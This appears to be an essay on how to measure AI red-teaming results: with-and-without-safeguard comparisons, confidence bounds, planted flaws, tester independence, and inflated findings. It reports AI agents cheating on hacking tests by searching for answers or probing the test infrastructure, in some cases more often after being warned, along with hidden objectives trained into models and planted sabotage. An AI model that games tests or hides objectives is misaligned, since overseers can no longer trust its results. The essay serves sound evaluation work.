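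A report that testers spent 2,000 hours attacking a model sounds reassuring. In the yoked experiments, people's belief in a useless drug depended much more on how often they saw it given than on whether they gave it themselves. Hard work may therefore mislead testers mainly because long hours produce many failed attacks. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) warns that red-teaming can become "security theater", because companies can adjust what they test for and then cite the exercise whenever someone raises a concern. That can happen even if nobody at the company has fooled themselves.

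The experiments most strongly support the worry that frequent failed attacks could make developers overrate their safeguards. People credit their own actions when good outcomes are frequent, and every failed attack looks like a good outcome for the safeguard. Gray Swan, a company that also tests models for AI developers, publishes a record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In one contest it covers, 4,508 people made about 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. Only 2.8% of the attempts worked, but 1,179 people, or 26%, broke a model at least once.

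If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance of working, someone who made 100 attempts would have had a 94% chance of at least one success, and people averaged more than 1,200 attempts each. So either most people made very few attempts or success depended heavily on who was attacking. If skill made the difference, thousands of failures by weak attackers are little evidence of what a strong one could do.

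### Testing with and without the safeguard

Suppose a red team makes 200 attacks on a model with a filter, and 12 succeed. The filter appears to block 94% of attacks, but the team can't tell how much it contributes until they run the same attacks without the filter.

| | Successes without the filter | Successes with the filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful filter | 60 (30%) | 12 (6%) | 24 points |
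| A nearly useless filter | 16 (8%) | 12 (6%) | 2 points |

With only 200 attacks, chance alone could easily produce the two-point difference. A fair comparison would go as follows.

1. Before the test, the team writes down the attacks it will use and what will count as a success.
2. It runs each automated attack with and without the safeguard. If people attack by hand, it assigns each person and task to one condition at random, because a tester who has just beaten the unprotected model will use what she learned on the protected one.
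3. It removes anything that would reveal the condition, shuffles the answers and gives them to graders who don't know which answers came from which condition.
4. It retests the safeguard it chooses on fresh attacks that played no part in the choice, since the winner of a comparison has probably been lucky (the optimiser's curse).

Automated attacks make the comparison precise, but they can make a safeguard look more effective than it is because they don't adapt when they are blocked. Human testers should therefore have the same amount of time in both conditions and be free to change their approach.

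Fresh attacks also matter for testing a patch. If developers patch the filter against the 12 successful attacks and rerun the same 200, all 200 may well fail, even if new attacks work as often as before.

The security company Dreadnode tested whether a warning stops AI agents from cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the company gave 22 models the same 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. The cheating rate was 33.0% with no warning and 8.5% with the strictest one. Dreadnode could not have measured the warning's effect without testing the models with no warning as well. The comparison also showed that some cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure, and that four models cheated more after a warning. With only 23 exercises per model, some of these increases could be chance.

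Graders make mistakes, and their mistakes can differ between conditions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the effect as

reported success rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate),

where t is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and f is the share of failures that the grader wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. Because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, the reported rates are 60% and 46%.

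A grader who knows that a filter was on might similarly give it the benefit of the doubt. In 2012, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues pooled 21 medical trials in which some assessors knew which patients had received the treatment and others did not. On average, the informed assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. Hiding whether a filter was on is harder if it always refuses in the same words, so the team should first replace every refusal with one neutral sentence. Some behaviours don't need a grader. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable opportunities to cheat into coding tasks, so that software can count the cheating.

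### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. If each attack has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a red team tries 300 attacks and none succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, the team would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a success.

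But the 300 attacks might be only ten ideas, each reworded 30 times. If all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the team has effectively run ten tests, and with n = 10 the bound is about 26%. Most cases fall between this and full independence. The table uses a beta-binomial model, one of the methods Kaur recommends for clustered tests.

| Correlation between versions of the same idea | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
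|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 7.4% |
| 1 (all succeed or all fail) | 26% |

Kaur similarly argues that when a skilled human tester tries a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, the whole sequence counts as one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start over without knowing what the first person tried.

Clean results are good evidence against common failures but very poor evidence against rare ones. Kaur calculates that a lab needs 299 independent tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, but almost 3,000 to rule out a rate of 0.1%. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests.

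Even a low success rate per attempt may be too high. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The red team's bound on the success rate also applies only to attacks like those it tried, and a real attacker will look for others.

Labs' reports seldom contain enough detail for readers to do these calculations. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests. Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, now an old model, stated that 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful answer. But staff sampled five answers to each prompt, and the report did not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate how often a user would have received a harmful answer.

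A clean result also means little if the red team would have failed to break an unsafe model too. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were (0.1/0.9). If the team instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall only to two-thirds of what they were (0.1/0.15). To weigh a clean result, a lab needs to know how often its red team finds real flaws.

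### Planted flaws

A lab can estimate what share of real flaws its red team finds by planting flaws of its own. Someone outside the team secretly weakens the system in known ways, for example by making the filter ignore one language or training the model to obey a secret phrase. The share of planted flaws that the team finds is the estimate.

If the team finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, it has found 60% of them. If it also finds 30 real flaws, the estimated total is

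30 ÷ (12/20) = 50,

so about 20 real flaws remain undiscovered.

Twenty planted flaws are too few for a precise estimate. If a team finds 12 of 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would put the number of real flaws between about 37 and 83. The estimate also assumes that planted and real flaws are equally easy to find. If real flaws are half as likely to be found, the team has found only 30% of about 100. People can plant only the flaws they think of, and a red team is likely to think of the same ones, so the method will usually overestimate the share of real flaws the team has found.

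Programmers were planting errors in software in the 1970s. Gerald Weinberg, who wrote an early description of the method, thought that hiding random errors in a program and recording how many the programmer found could counter overconfidence. Planting errors gives testers the quick, clear feedback that safety work usually lacks. Experienced people can sometimes judge well without that feedback. When 30 professional engineers estimated the number of defects after a software inspection, their median error was zero, although individual estimates could still have been far too high or too low.

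AI researchers have begun to plant flaws as well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that labs instruct a model to sabotage work in a realistic test environment, then report what share of the sabotage their oversight catches. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a hidden objective into a model and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, while the fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not.

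A lab that doesn't want to plant flaws can estimate how many exist by having two teams search separately. If the first team finds 30 flaws and the second finds 25, with 15 in common, the second team found half of the flaws that the first team found. If it also found half of all flaws, there are about 50. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that such estimates are sometimes extremely high or low. They will be too low if both teams find the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones.

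### Who should do the testing

| | Internal team | Outside team | Public bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Low, since the lab employs the testers | Higher, but the lab may control pay and access | High for each participant, but the organiser chooses the targets |
| Knowledge | Detailed knowledge of the system | Depends on how much access the lab gives | Little inside knowledge, but very varied ideas |
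| Incentives | Pressure not to delay a launch | Wish for future work or access | Payment for successful attacks |

Internal teams can test early and often. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that the team automated some of its work because the growing number of products made fully manual testing impractical. Automation produces more attempts, but it improves the bound only if it also produces more independent ideas.

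In 2025, independent testers broke defences that their designers had rated as strong. But an outside team that hopes for further work has a reason to be lenient. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has an employment check that misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. The example of an evaluator who receives a job offer from the lab under review is invented, so it demonstrates a loophole, not actual misconduct. Paying testers from a central fund, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, would not remove the incentive to protect future access.

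Public bounties pay strangers for successful attacks. *Reality Check* (2025) notes that participants need no expertise in attacking AI and may find failures that experts don't anticipate, such as those that appear in another language or culture. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer in Gray Swan's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. Since then, attacks have become more technical, because many models now work as agents that browse the web and act for users. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do the work. An unclaimed prize may therefore mean that the model is secure, or only that the prize was too small to attract the people who could win it.

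The labs have some influence over bounties too. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for a Gray Swan contest in October 2026. Participants in the public contests attack only models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan sometimes uses models without safeguards in private contests, where it vets the testers and has them sign nondisclosure agreements. A comparison with and without safeguards would therefore have to take place in a private contest.

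### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 sets of tests and reports on 78 models. The company writes the tests, publishes the results and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train their models on them. It gets many of the attacks from its public contests, so the tracker combines an outside team's work with a bounty.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Chance can't explain the gap between Astra and Gemini, but the smaller gaps are less certain because the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

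Repeating a scenario shows how consistently a model behaves in that situation, but it doesn't add a new scenario to the test. By the same formula as before, a model that never cheated in 25 independent scenarios could still cheat in up to 11% of similar ones. A good score on one hazard also doesn't carry over to others. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in web pages and other content, but some of them cheated fairly often.

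A single attack had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical weapons safeguards. If attacks succeeded independently at that rate, someone who made 50 of them would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, because real attacks are not independent. But Faisal reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weaker under sustained pressure.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to the developers it ranks. One result suggests it doesn't simply favour its partners. It is developing 12 further tests with Nvidia, yet it rates an Nvidia model as highly vulnerable on its tracker, with a 94.3% chance that hidden instructions will succeed within 15 attempts.

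The tracker doesn't record what developers expected, so it can't show whether they have an illusion of control. A lab could fill this gap with little effort by asking the people who built the safeguards, and equally informed colleagues who didn't, to forecast a new model's scores before Gray Swan tests it. The tracker still wouldn't show which safeguard produced a good score, because that requires a comparison with the safeguard off.

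### When red teams exaggerate

A red team that earns money or prestige only by finding faults has an incentive to inflate the number it reports. It can count harmless answers as dangerous, report one flaw several times, or keep trying until something works. Little direct evidence shows how often rewards have this effect, but published research on attack methods has similar problems, and the researchers who produce it also benefit from high success rates.

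Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that had used 160 supposedly harmful prompts. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited. In another study, researchers reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one, but they had given the new attack 392 tries per prompt and the older one a single try. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try will work at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

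Honest graders can also exaggerate a problem when real successes are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 attacks succeed, and a grader recognises all 20 but wrongly counts 1% of the failures as successes. The report will list about 120 successes, and only a sixth of them will be real.

Tests can also make a model look more capable of harm than it is. In Dreadnode's exercises, models passed 41.5% of the time without a warning but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Kouremetis points out that Anthropic reported near-perfect scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, without an audit for cheating. A model that searches the testing system for the answers is still worrying, but for a different reason.

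When testers exaggerate their findings, a lab may delay a useful model or abandon a safeguard that works, and staff who spend weeks on trivial reports may start to ignore serious ones. A lab can reduce the temptation to exaggerate by defining severity levels before the contest, paying only for attacks that someone else can reproduce, and paying once for each distinct flaw. It can also pay testers for a thorough search that finds nothing, provided they document what they tried.

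Planted flaws help here too if the lab adds decoys, such as answers that look alarming but contain nothing dangerous. Suppose two teams each find 16 of 20 planted flaws, but one reports 2 of 20 decoys as dangerous and the other reports 15. If the lab pays only for flaws found, both teams earn the same, so it should also deduct pay for each decoy reported.
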